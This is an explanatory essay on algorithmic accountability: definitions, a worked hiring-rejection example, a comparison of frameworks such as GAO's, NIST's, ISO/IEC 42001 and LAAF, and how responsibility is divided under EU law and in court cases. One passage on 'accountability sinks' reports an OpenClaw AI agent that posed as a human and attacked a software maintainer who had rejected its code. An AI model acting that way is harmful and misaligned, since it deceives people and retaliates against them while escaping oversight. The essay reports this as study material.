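# Algorithmic accountability frameworks: how transparency, explainability and responsibility fit together in practice

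## What it takes to hold someone accountable for an algorithm

Algorithmic accountability concerns who must answer for the automated systems that organisations use to make, or help make, decisions about people. Banks use such systems to score borrowers, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to check benefit claims. Some systems follow rules that a programmer wrote, while others use machine learning to derive rules from past data. An algorithmic accountability framework is a set of arrangements that determines who answers for a system, to whom, with what evidence and with what consequences. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have published many such frameworks.

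In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. Many people contribute to a program, so it is hard to blame any one of them; developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs"; people blame the computer as if it were a person; and software firms own their products but disclaim liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning has strengthened all four barriers. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) begins with a well-known example from hiring. Amazon developed a program to screen CVs and found in testing that it put women at a disadvantage, which an applicant who saw only her own rejection could not have discovered.

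### Bovens's definition

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to count what they owned, and his agents entered the results in the Domesday Books. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, tells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which he wrote to find out whether the European Union had the accountability deficits its critics complained of. He called the word "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and could not use it for this purpose as it stood.

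Bovens's remedy was to define accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must give its account to that forum and feel obliged to do so, which rules out propaganda and general announcements to the public.

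Judgement also needs a standard. Bovens does not list one separately among his seven conditions, though he observes that different forums apply different criteria to the same conduct. In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) make the standard a separate feature, with the question "according to what?" For an AI system, the standard may be a law, an ethical principle or a technical benchmark, and a system can meet one while failing another.

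Scholars have disagreed most about the consequences. Some hold that reporting, debate and a verdict are enough. Bovens thinks that the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, separates being held to account from merely passing on information. The sanction can be a fine or a ruined reputation. An ombudsman who can only recommend may still get results, because parliament can put pressure on the minister. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. His model is the Magna Carta of 1215, under which four of twenty-five elected barons could take a grievance to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of armed force. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, likewise recognises an accountability relation only when actor, forum, standards, process and implications are all present.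 Novelli and colleagues are more lenient, and call an arrangement that lacks reporting, oversight or enforcement a surrogate. The strict reading is better for testing an arrangement because it identifies the missing parts that would obstruct a complainant.

The definition excludes some things that people commonly call accountability. Consulting the public before a system goes live gives people a say, but nobody yet has any conduct to justify. Giving orders is a different kind of control. In later work, Bovens also distinguished this institutional sense of accountability from the word's use as praise for good behaviour, which is usually what companies mean when they call themselves accountable.

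### One rejected application

Suppose Leila applies to a chain of garden centres for a job as a payroll clerk. The chain screens applicants with software bought from a vendor. The software compares her CV with those of past employees and scores her 41 out of 100. The chain has set the cut-off at 60, so nobody in the personnel office opens her file, and she gets a rejection email within the hour. Leila has nine years of payroll experience, but she also spent two years at home looking after her father, and she suspects that this gap is why she didn't get an interview.

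If the arrangement is complete, its parts look like this:

| Part | Question | In Leila's case |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who answers? | The employer, which chose the software and set the cut-off; perhaps also the vendor, for how it built and tested the product |
| Forum | To whom? | A regulator or an employment tribunal; before that, a manager with authority to reopen the file |
| Account | What must the actor explain? | What the software measured, how it arrived at 41, and why a career gap should count against a payroll clerk |
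| Standard | Judged by what? | Discrimination law and the employer's own criteria for the job |
| Consequences | What may follow? | A fresh look at the application, compensation, or an order to stop using the software |

Novelli and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a bank answers to a customer for the program that rated her creditworthiness from discriminatory data. The customer is the forum in that case, and she can ask for an explanation and may get the decision revised. Leila would be a weak forum because, although she can ask questions and reach her own verdict, it has no consequences unless somebody with power backs it.

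### The neighbouring terms

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its use or the organisation behind it. The garden-centre chain is transparent, in a small way, if it tells applicants on its careers page that software screens them. People most often mistake transparency for accountability, and *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, lists "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI. Bovens distinguishes the two because information can be public without any particular forum examining it. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), a review of 67 articles, describes transparency as passively letting others look for themselves, while accountability requires an actor to come forward and explain.

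Openness does not guarantee explainability either, which is the degree to which someone can give reasons for a system's outputs in a form that the audience can use. The vendor could publish all its source code and Leila would still not know why she scored 41. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) cites British guidance that separates explanations of how an organisation designed and runs a system from explanations of what happened in a particular case. Leila needs the second kind, though a regulator may care more about the first.

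Auditability means that records and access are good enough for an independent party to test claims about a system. The vendor therefore can't choose what reviewers see, as it can when it publishes information, even a great deal of it. Williams and colleagues describe this as the difference between information that the operator pushes out and information that a reviewer pulls. Auditability is also easy to confuse with an audit. A system can be fully auditable even if nobody has ever examined it, and an auditor can report on a barely auditable system using only the vendor's summary.

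Responsibility is the assignment of duties before an event and of blame or repair after it. People often confuse it with accountability, partly because many languages don't separate the two. Bovens notes that French, German, Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese have no exact equivalent for the English pair. Novelli and colleagues distinguish accountability by its need for an outside questioner. The personnel manager may feel morally responsible for Leila's rejection, but she becomes accountable only when someone else can question her about it.

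Liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm, is narrower than responsibility and does not always depend on fault. Cooper and colleagues point out that the law may make an actor liable because it has the money to pay or holds a certain position, even where it did not directly cause the harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays without anyone having to show that it was careless. An employer can also pay compensation without being held accountable, for example by settling a claim on condition that it never has to explain anything.

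Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. An explanation can be clear and true without giving someone that ability. If Leila learns that the gap lowered her score by 25 points, but the employer has no procedure for reopening a file, she knows the reason but has no way to change the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as the ability to alter a past decision and adds that it depends on background conditions such as suitable legal guardrails, which no explanation can supply. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) reports that policy documents tend to treat contestability as a result of explanations, which conflates the two.

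### Taking the parts away

Now remove one part of Leila's arrangement at a time and leave the rest in place.

Accountability requires records. The employer deletes scores after a week and the vendor overwrites its model with every update, so although Leila has a named employer and a tribunal willing to hear her, nobody can reconstruct what happened to her application. She cannot show that the software penalised the gap, or that it misread a date and calculated a gap of twelve years. Testing the current version would not show how the earlier one treated her. Cofone and Strandburg quote earlier legal scholarship saying that people struggled to challenge automated decisions because the systems kept no audit trail showing the reasons. The employer can no longer prove that it treated her fairly, either.

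Suppose instead that the records survive but nobody can use them to explain the result. Leila knows her score and the data that went in. She cannot tell whether to correct a mistake in the data, argue that career gaps have no bearing on payroll work, or allege discrimination, and each would need different evidence. She also doesn't know what to change before she applies elsewhere. The lack of reasons hurts an individual complainant more than a regulator, which can still use the stored scores to compare how many women and how many men cleared the cut-off, without knowing how the software reached any single result.

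With no named actor, the employer tells Leila that the software made the assessment, and the vendor tells her that customers set their own cut-offs. She has evidence and an argument, but nobody has to respond to them, and a tribunal cannot hear a claim without a respondent. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and says the forum can get around it by holding the organisation as a whole to account and leaving it to work out internally who did what. A law that named the employer as the actor would give Leila a respondent immediately, even if dividing the blame between the two firms took longer.

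Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some gaps of this kind will close only if the set-up changes. They borrow the term "accountability sink" for a structure, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque program, that absorbs blame so that no one has to answer. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent using a human identity attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code, and its operator could not be identified. The researchers applied their own questions to three public documents, so the result illustrates the method more than it measures the problem. Leila's situation is milder because both firms can be identified.

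In the last case, the forum has no power to compel the employer. Leila has her score, a reason and a named employer, but the only body that will hear her is an advice charity. The charity can write to the employer and publish what it learns, but it cannot make the employer hand over records, reopen the file or pay. That may be enough. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) observes that most disputes over algorithmic decisions are unlikely to reach a court and instead end in negotiation, and argues that decision makers who stay committed to their own principles should overturn a decision when the evidence goes against it. That commitment is a lot to assume, because an employer that no longer cares about Leila's good opinion can stop replying.

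### What seeing inside a system can and cannot do

Many proposals for algorithmic accountability start by demanding that someone reveal how a system works. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) explain why that may change nothing. They trace the demand to the reasoning that observing a system yields insight, and that insight yields the knowledge people need to govern it. They then list ten ways this reasoning fails.

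Several of the ten apply directly to Leila. Exposure relies on shame, so it works only on those with something to lose from it. Data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness. Publication also shifts the labour onto individuals, who must each find the information, make sense of it and act on it alone. An organisation can disclose so much that the important page gets lost. Full access does not bring understanding either. When Google's photo software gave a grossly offensive label to pictures of Black people, engineers who could see the whole system could not say precisely where the fault lay.

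Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should look across a system as well as into it, at the institutions and habits around the code. Leila's case supports this conclusion. The cut-off of 60, the purchase contract and the personnel office's habit of not opening files below the line all contributed to her rejection, and none of them is in the software. Ananny and Crawford's argument is conceptual and built from examples, and it does not show how often disclosure fails. Research on algorithm registers, the public lists in which authorities describe the systems they use, lends the argument some support. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) finds a recurring conclusion in the literature that registers work better for an organisation's own reflection than for outside scrutiny. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) had already suggested in *Transparent to whom?* that this is because no one can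 hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience able to interpret what it sees.

The reply is that a forum cannot judge what it knows nothing about, however much power it has. Bovens himself calls open government a very important prerequisite of accountability, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* states that accountability "is impossible without some forms of transparency". Cofone and Strandburg make the argument most fully. They treat those who build and use decision systems as agents of the public, with interests of their own. Secrecy lets these agents hide careless or self-serving choices, and they can always say that disclosure would help applicants game the system or competitors copy it. The public needs disclosure to catch agents who say this in bad faith, so Cofone and Strandburg would not leave the decision about disclosure to the agents.

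They would tailor disclosure to the audience. Leila would get the reasons for her score, and a regulator would get the details of the training data. The decision maker can disclose error rates and the spread of outcomes across groups first, because these reveal little that cheats or rivals could use. A strong disparity would then create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision maker could try to rebut.

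Ananny and Crawford could accept most of this. They deny only that seeing inside a system is enough to hold it to account, and they allow that doing so may require access to its code. The remaining question is how much a forum needs to see, which depends on what it has to decide. A court applying strict liability needs proof of the harm and the name of the firm, but doesn't need to examine the model. A regulator that suspects the garden-centre chain of discrimination can begin with the pass rates. Leila, who wants her file reopened, needs to know about the 25 points.

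## Choosing among the published frameworks

Leila's employer would have plenty of published guidance to choose from if it wanted to treat the next applicant better. Some of it helps an organisation work out whom it must answer to. Most of it deals with the evidence an answer would rest on, such as records, test results and job descriptions. An organisation can compare the frameworks by asking what each requires, in what order, who checks the work, and what happens if it is bad or missing. Most frameworks offer little on the last two points.

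### Starting from the purpose

The most general framework is a set of six questions from Williams and colleagues. An organisation asks why it wants accountability, how it might achieve it, who should answer, to whom, for what, and by what measure. The question of purpose comes first because it narrows the answers to the others. If the aim is to compensate people for harm, the obvious mechanism is a civil claim, in which whoever caused the harm answers to the people who suffered it and a court applies its standard of negligence. If the garden-centre chain only wants to know why its software rejects good payroll clerks, senior managers can question the personnel office and judge the answers against company policy.

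An organisation that skips the question of purpose may try to satisfy everyone. Williams and colleagues call this "multiple accountabilities disorder", a term from Koppell's study of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Such an organisation may be accountable in the wrong sense, like a judge who takes orders, or try to be accountable in every sense and satisfy nobody.

The six questions don't provide for anyone to check the answers or impose a penalty. A court or regulator would do both, if the answers lead to one. Williams and colleagues drew on policy documents and earlier scholarship, and collected no data on organisations that had tried the exercise. A company that answers all six questions still has to gather its evidence.

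### Evidence for an outside reviewer

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, took their method from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. A court reviewing such a decision asks whether the official followed a proper process, for example by considering all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones, and seldom whether the outcome was right. A reviewer can often check the process without understanding the model. In Leila's case, the reviewer would ask who chose career gaps as a factor and whether the software had the right dates for hers. Cobbe and colleagues also apply this method to private firms, though they don't propose holding firms to public-law standards.

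Their framework has four stages, divided into twelve steps:

1. Commissioning covers the definition of the problem, the impact assessment and procurement.
2. Model building covers data collection, the preparation of the data, training and testing.
3. Decision-making covers deployment, use and the consequences of each decision.
4. Investigation covers audits and the disclosure of records.

Staff may move back and forth between the steps. At each step, they identify who might have to answer to whom, then choose records that suit the person or body reviewing them. Recording everything would overwhelm the reviewer and put personal data at risk. The records must also show what people actually did. The chain's manual may require managers to look at borderline applications, but only a log of opened files would show whether they do.

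A compliance team, a regulator, a court or the affected person may do the checking, depending on the forum. Cobbe and colleagues set no penalty and concede that even useful transparency "will only go so far without substantive accountability and control mechanisms".

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote its framework from an auditor's perspective. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists 31 practices: nine on governance, eight on data, nine on performance and five on monitoring. An agency sets goals, assigns roles, documents where its data came from, defines performance measures and tests against them. Once the system is running, the agency decides how much drift (gradual change in the data or the model) it will accept and records how it corrected any excess.

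Each practice comes with questions, audit procedures and types of evidence to collect, so an agency can see in advance what an auditor will ask for. Participants in an expert forum convened by GAO said outside assessors should receive test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code. A buyer of commercial software, such as the garden-centre chain, may not have that much access. The framework sets no penalty for a poor result, but GAO can report its findings to Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets and can call their heads to explain themselves.

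### Checking before launch

Both of those frameworks prepare an organisation for questions from outside. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues (2020) describe an audit that a company carries out on itself before releasing a product. They call it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

In the scoping stage, auditors read the product team's requirements and the company's declared ethical principles, and do little work with the system itself. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which describe who might be harmed and how badly. In the mapping stage, they list everyone who worked on the product, interview them and begin a failure modes and effects analysis. In this safety engineering method, staff list the foreseeable ways a product could fail and what each failure would do.

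The auditors then collect the documents that the product team should already have. These include a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was created, and a model card, which gives a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If any documents are missing, the auditors may be able to write them or make the team do so. In the testing stage, they feed the system inputs chosen to make it fail, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. The reflection stage produces a final report, a repair plan agreed between auditors and engineers, and a design history file. This file, an idea from medical-device regulation, contains enough documents to reconstruct the main decisions.

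Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that the booth may not work for autistic people and others whose expressions differ from those in the training data. The company could train the model on more varied faces, make the automatic trigger optional and go ahead. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where one kind of error may separate a family and the other may leave a child to die. In this case, the company may stall or cancel the project.

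Cancelling a product is a serious consequence, but the company's leadership decides whether to do it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Another problem is that the auditors test the product against the company's own principles, and a system could satisfy all of them and still break discrimination law. Raji and colleagues also don't specify how close the results for two groups must be before a product passes.

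### Running a whole organisation

NIST's risk management framework covers everything an organisation does with AI, whereas an audit covers one product at a time. The framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and assigns roles. Under Map, it identifies the setting and the people a system could affect. Under Measure, it tests for the risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. Organisations usually begin with Govern and then repeat the other three as a system changes.

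The latest final version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still 1.0, from 2023. NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 on 9 December 2026 under a new name, the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework. The name reflects the US administration's attempt to replace the term "artificial intelligence", but the framework still covers ordinary AI systems. According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft keeps the four functions and 72 subcategories, says more about generative AI and agents, and clarifies an organisation's roles. It is compatible with version 1.0, and NIST is taking comments until 8 February. Both versions are voluntary, and NIST does not inspect the organisations that adopt them or penalise those that apply them badly.

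ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Leaders set a policy and assign roles, staff plan for risks and operate the controls, and the organisation evaluates the results and corrects problems. An organisation can hire a certification body to audit the system. An organisation that fails the audit doesn't get a certificate, or loses the one it has. The auditor is external, but the organisation chooses and pays it. The certificate covers the management system rather than individual decisions, so Leila's employer could hold one and still reject her because of a misread date.

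### When the software runs on someone else's model

Many vendors now build products on another company's large language model, which adds one more firm that can disclaim responsibility. *LAAF* assigns accountability layer by layer. The bottom layer is the model, which is the responsibility of its provider and anyone who has retrained it. The next layer is the application, with its rules and logs, followed by human review. The organisation that uses the product is responsible for the top layer, which covers governance, audits and redress.

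*LAAF* gives the example of a doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's options for blood-thinning drugs. The bottom layer records which version of the model answered. The application supplies a source for each claim and gives no answer when its uncertainty is too high. A named clinician overrules one unsupported sentence and writes down why. The hospital logs this, and if a later audit finds that the application repeatedly gives no answer to the same kind of question, staff change its settings. A patient who was harmed would have a way to seek redress.

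*LAAF* identifies the boundary between the application and the model beneath it as the place where accountability most often breaks down in practice. A hospital, for example, can direct its own staff but not the model's provider. It can only choose a different model, negotiate better terms or rely on the provider's legal duties. *LAAF* also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it does not yet fit AI agents, which may complete an action before anyone can review it.

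### What each framework supplies

The table sets the seven frameworks against five things that a working arrangement needs.

| Framework | Explanation | Audit evidence | Named responsibility | External forum | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six questions (Williams and colleagues) | Helps decide what kind is needed | Helps decide what a forum may request | Asks who answers | Asks to whom | Only what the chosen forum brings |
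| Reviewability (Cobbe and colleagues) | Optional, as one record among many | Yes, at twelve steps | Managers, developers and users, by stage | The organisation must identify it | None |
| Internal audit (Raji and colleagues) | Little | Yes, including test results | A record of who contributed | None | Delay or cancellation, if leaders agree |
| 31 practices (GAO) | Information on design, operation and limits | Yes, with audit procedures | Yes | Auditors, including GAO for federal agencies | None of its own |
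| Risk management framework (NIST) | Partly, as one of several aims | Partly, through testing and documentation | Yes, under Govern | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Little | Yes, on the management system | Yes | A certification body, if hired | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| *LAAF* | Sources and uncertainty for each output | Yes, at every layer | Yes, by layer | Only what the law provides | None |

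The two right-hand columns are the emptiest. None of the seven frameworks gives a rejected applicant a body that must hear her complaint and can order the employer to act, so a company could adopt several of them and be as free to ignore her as before.

### Documents that nobody has to read

Critics say that voluntary frameworks suit the companies. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that developers could adopt superficial ethical measures to avoid regulation, and argue for binding rules. A company that has completed many assessments can look accountable even though nobody outside it has the right to question it. Loose use of the word "accountability" makes this easier. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, cite an earlier survey of computer science research, which found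 that developers often built some feature and called it accountability.

Defenders answer that a voluntary framework can gain force from elsewhere. Banking is a clear example. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, and OCC (2026) gives its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Many of its headings, such as governance, data, vendors, testing, documentation and internal audit, resemble those in the NIST and GAO frameworks. But an OCC examiner will read the bank's documents, and the OCC can order the bank to change its conduct or fine it.

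Contracts and procurement rules can serve some of the same purposes. Cobbe and colleagues advise buyers to secure ways to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. As an example of what can happen otherwise, they cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected intellectual property. A public body can avoid this by making disclosure a condition of purchase before it signs the contract.

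A forum may punish an actor for failing to give an account or for what the account reveals, a distinction Kacianka and Pretschner take from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg. The first kind of penalty is much easier to write into a contract. The garden-centre chain could withhold part of the vendor's fee until the scoring logs arrive, without having to prove that the software discriminates.

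The defenders are right that an outside power can turn a voluntary document into evidence, but a contract only makes the vendor answer to the chain. It gives Leila nothing, since she did not sign it. Only a law, or a regulator acting under one, can entitle her to an answer from the chain itself, and no one can count on a law before it applies. *LAAF* treats the high-risk duties in the European Union's AI Act as in force since August 2026, but the EU had already postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

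### Evidence of use and effect

No one has shown that any of these frameworks reduces wrongful decisions, which makes them harder to recommend. *LAAF* compares its framework with fourteen other instruments, including NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and none of these fifteen instruments reports validation in deployment. LAAF is the only one to meet all seven criteria, but its authors chose the criteria and assigned the scores themselves, without a second rater.

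The same review covered 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications. Few tested whether human oversight catches harmful outputs, or whether an organisation's response to an incident leads to lasting change. The evidence was strongest for technical controls close to the model and weakest for human oversight and monitoring after release, the two areas where the law is most detailed.

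The evidence for the other frameworks is indirect. GAO had officials and specialists validate its practices independently, which suggests that the list makes sense to practitioners but doesn't show that agencies following it make fewer mistakes. NIST drew on more than three years of user feedback for its new draft, so organisations do use version 1.0, but gHale doesn't say how many or with what results. Raji and colleagues point out that internal audits have helped to control risk in finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals. Those industries also have outside regulators, as Raji and colleagues note, so their record cannot show what internal audits achieve alone.

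The choice of framework also depends on who will do the work. In testimony to the US Senate, Ariga (2023), who had helped to lead GAO's project, said that each federal agency was struggling to hire and keep staff with digital skills. An agency without such staff may answer every question on GAO's list but be unable to tell whether the answers are any good.

### Making the choice

Since nobody has shown that one framework works better than another, an organisation has to choose by fit. It can proceed in this order:

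1. Write down who can already demand an account of the system, and what they can do if the answer is poor. If nobody can, name a body to receive the account and give it some power, because no framework will do this.
2. Work out what that body would need in order to reach a judgement.
3. Pick the framework that produces this evidence at the stage the system has reached. Reviewability is most useful before a purchase, and an internal audit before a launch.
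4. Fix the consequences of missing or bad evidence before signing the contract or releasing the product.

A public agency usually answers to several forums, including courts, a legislature and the people it decides about, so it should first spend an afternoon on the six questions. A federal agency in the United States can then build on GAO's practices, because GAO's auditors have the matching questions. An agency elsewhere can adapt those practices with its own audit office. Before buying anything, the agency should use the commissioning stage of reviewability to decide what records and access the supplier must provide. An agency with no one who can interpret test results needs to budget for an outside assessor or choose a system its staff can understand.

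When a company buys software, the vendor has already done most of the model building out of the company's sight. The contract is the company's best chance to get test results, notice of updates and a right to inspect, and the twelve steps make a good checklist for negotiating it. NIST's framework suits the company's own share of the work, such as deciding who may set a cut-off score. The company can start with version 1.0 now, because the draft would require few changes. ISO/IEC 42001 is worth the extra cost mainly if customers want to see a certificate. If the product runs on a language model, LAAF helps separate the buyer's duties from those of the vendor and the model's provider. A national bank in the United States should start with the OCC's framework instead, because its examiners will start there too.

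A developer should carry out the internal audit, because it has full access to the system and can still change the design. It can fix some of the procedure's weaknesses by adding the law to the list of principles, setting the passing thresholds before testing begins, and sending the report to someone outside the product team who has authority to stop the launch. Raji and colleagues allow a lighter version where the stakes are low, which would suit the photo booth better than a program that sorts job applicants. Customers should still ask for the test results, because a vendor's ISO certificate would not show the garden-centre chain whether the software marks down people who have spent two years caring for a parent.

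## Assigning responsibility across developer, vendor and user

When Leila's employer points to the software and the vendor points to the cut-off, neither is lying, because each firm controlled only part of what happened to her. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame in such a case. Legislators and courts still have to hold someone responsible, and they have done so based on a firm's role, the job it took over from someone else, or its ability to pay for an injury.

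### How blame gets lost

Nissenbaum's first barrier, many hands, arises at several levels. Nobody in a software company makes every decision about a product, separate teams write separate parts of it, and the finished program depends on other programs and on hardware. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning involves more people. One team defines the problem and picks the data, another trains and compares models, and a third monitors the chosen model after release. Many teams also start from a model that another company trained for general use. If the resulting system treats women worse than men, the cause may be the data, the choice of model, or a use the original developer never planned for.

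*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured a small version of this problem in film and shopping recommendations. In the film example, nine search methods each nominate up to 200 films, and the software merges and ranks the nominations and displays ten. One user's list left out *Mary Poppins*. Switching off one method, which had never nominated the film, changed nothing. Switching off three other methods instead did not bring the film back either. But switching off all four raised *Mary Poppins* to sixth place, because the first method had been supporting its rivals.

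The researchers count a component as responsible if it becomes decisive after other changes that leave the outcome the same. Across 258,809 cases, the usual check of removing one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the responsible components, and in some set-ups only 0.36%. They could rerun every combination because they had built the whole system, but firms that share a loan decision can seldom do such reruns. They also make no claim about legal blame. Their result is still a good reason to distrust a vendor who says that the outcome would have been the same without its product, because if two firms each supplied a sufficient reason for a refusal, both could truthfully say so.

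The second barrier is the excuse that "bugs" are unavoidable. Machine learning makes this excuse more believable because every statistical model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate in testing. If it is equally accurate in clinics, its developers can describe each missed tumour as expected, even though people decided that 94% was good enough.

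People can also use the same figure to blame the computer, the third barrier, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Northpointe, whose software predicted whether defendants would reoffend, did something similar when journalists reported racial bias in its scores. It replied that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and pointed to one by which its scores showed no bias. The fourth barrier is ownership without liability, which also lets a vendor call its model a trade secret when an auditor asks to see it.

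These barriers can weaken. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists came to expect developers to look for discrimination and correct it, though they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable result of biased data.

### When nobody could have known

The four barriers hide people who deserve blame, but in 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes no such person exists. As Lima and colleagues summarise his argument, we hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee. A machine that keeps learning after its release may do things its makers, owners and operators could neither control nor foresee. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

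The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that responsibility gaps arise only when people choose to build and release systems they cannot control, and that they can be held responsible for that choice. Champagne and Tonkens, writing about military robots, propose that a person of high enough standing accept responsibility in advance. Some makers of self-driving cars have similarly promised to accept responsibility for crashes. Other scholars would hold the machine responsible, but a machine can't suffer punishment, and its makers could use it to avoid blame.

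Johnson's reply works well for organisations. A bank is responsible for buying its model, setting the cut-off and deciding how often to check the results, even if it didn't foresee that the model would refuse a particular nurse. Matthias still has a point about blame, because it would be unfair to hold the bank's staff culpable for an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. For compensation, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, so that victims no longer bear the cost of bad luck. The drawback is that being careful doesn't reduce what a firm has to pay when harm occurs.

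### Providers and deployers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns most of its duties by role, before anything has gone wrong. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The Act classes software that scores borrowers or screens job applicants as high-risk. The provider of such a system has more duties than the deployer because it controls the design. It must manage the system's risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and give customers instructions. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

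Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. A bank that bought a scoring program and relabelled it as its own would take on the provider's duties. RGPD's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* allows the bank and its vendor to divide the work differently by contract.

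Two roles don't cover everybody in the chain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the Act's categories. Article 25 therefore also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components and services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. But the Act doesn't give a small provider any more bargaining power over a large supplier, and using any model contract terms is voluntary.

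None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

- Stand-alone systems in listed fields have until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review names employment and credit assessment among these fields.
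- Systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

The Act gives a grace period to high-risk systems that are already on the market when its new duties begin, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus clarified the scope of this period. Such a system is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could start selling a credit scorer in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and avoid the duties for years. The people it scores would have to rely on older law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

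### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A firm may make them only in certain cases, for example with the person's explicit consent, and usually has to provide safeguards such as human review. Credit agencies could argue that this restriction didn't apply to them because they only calculated the scores that banks used to make decisions.

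A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court of Justice of the European Union calls OQ, after receiving her score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method. It refused to say how it weighted the data, calling the weighting a trade secret, and added that its customers made the lending decisions. The Court rejected this last argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21.

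The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. Had the Court ruled otherwise, the bank would have had to explain to OQ a calculation it had never seen, and SCHUFA, which had the calculation, would have had no duty to her under Article 22.

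The Court did not say how "strongly" a bank must rely on a score for Article 22 to cover the agency that produced it. The agency may fall outside Article 22 if the bank's staff really weigh the score against income and savings, but probably doesn't if they approve every refusal without looking. An outsider can't easily tell which is happening, and the agency might not know either, because the bank has the lending files.

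### Workday and the employer's job

Workday, an American personnel software company, has made much the same argument as SCHUFA. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 without getting one. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination.

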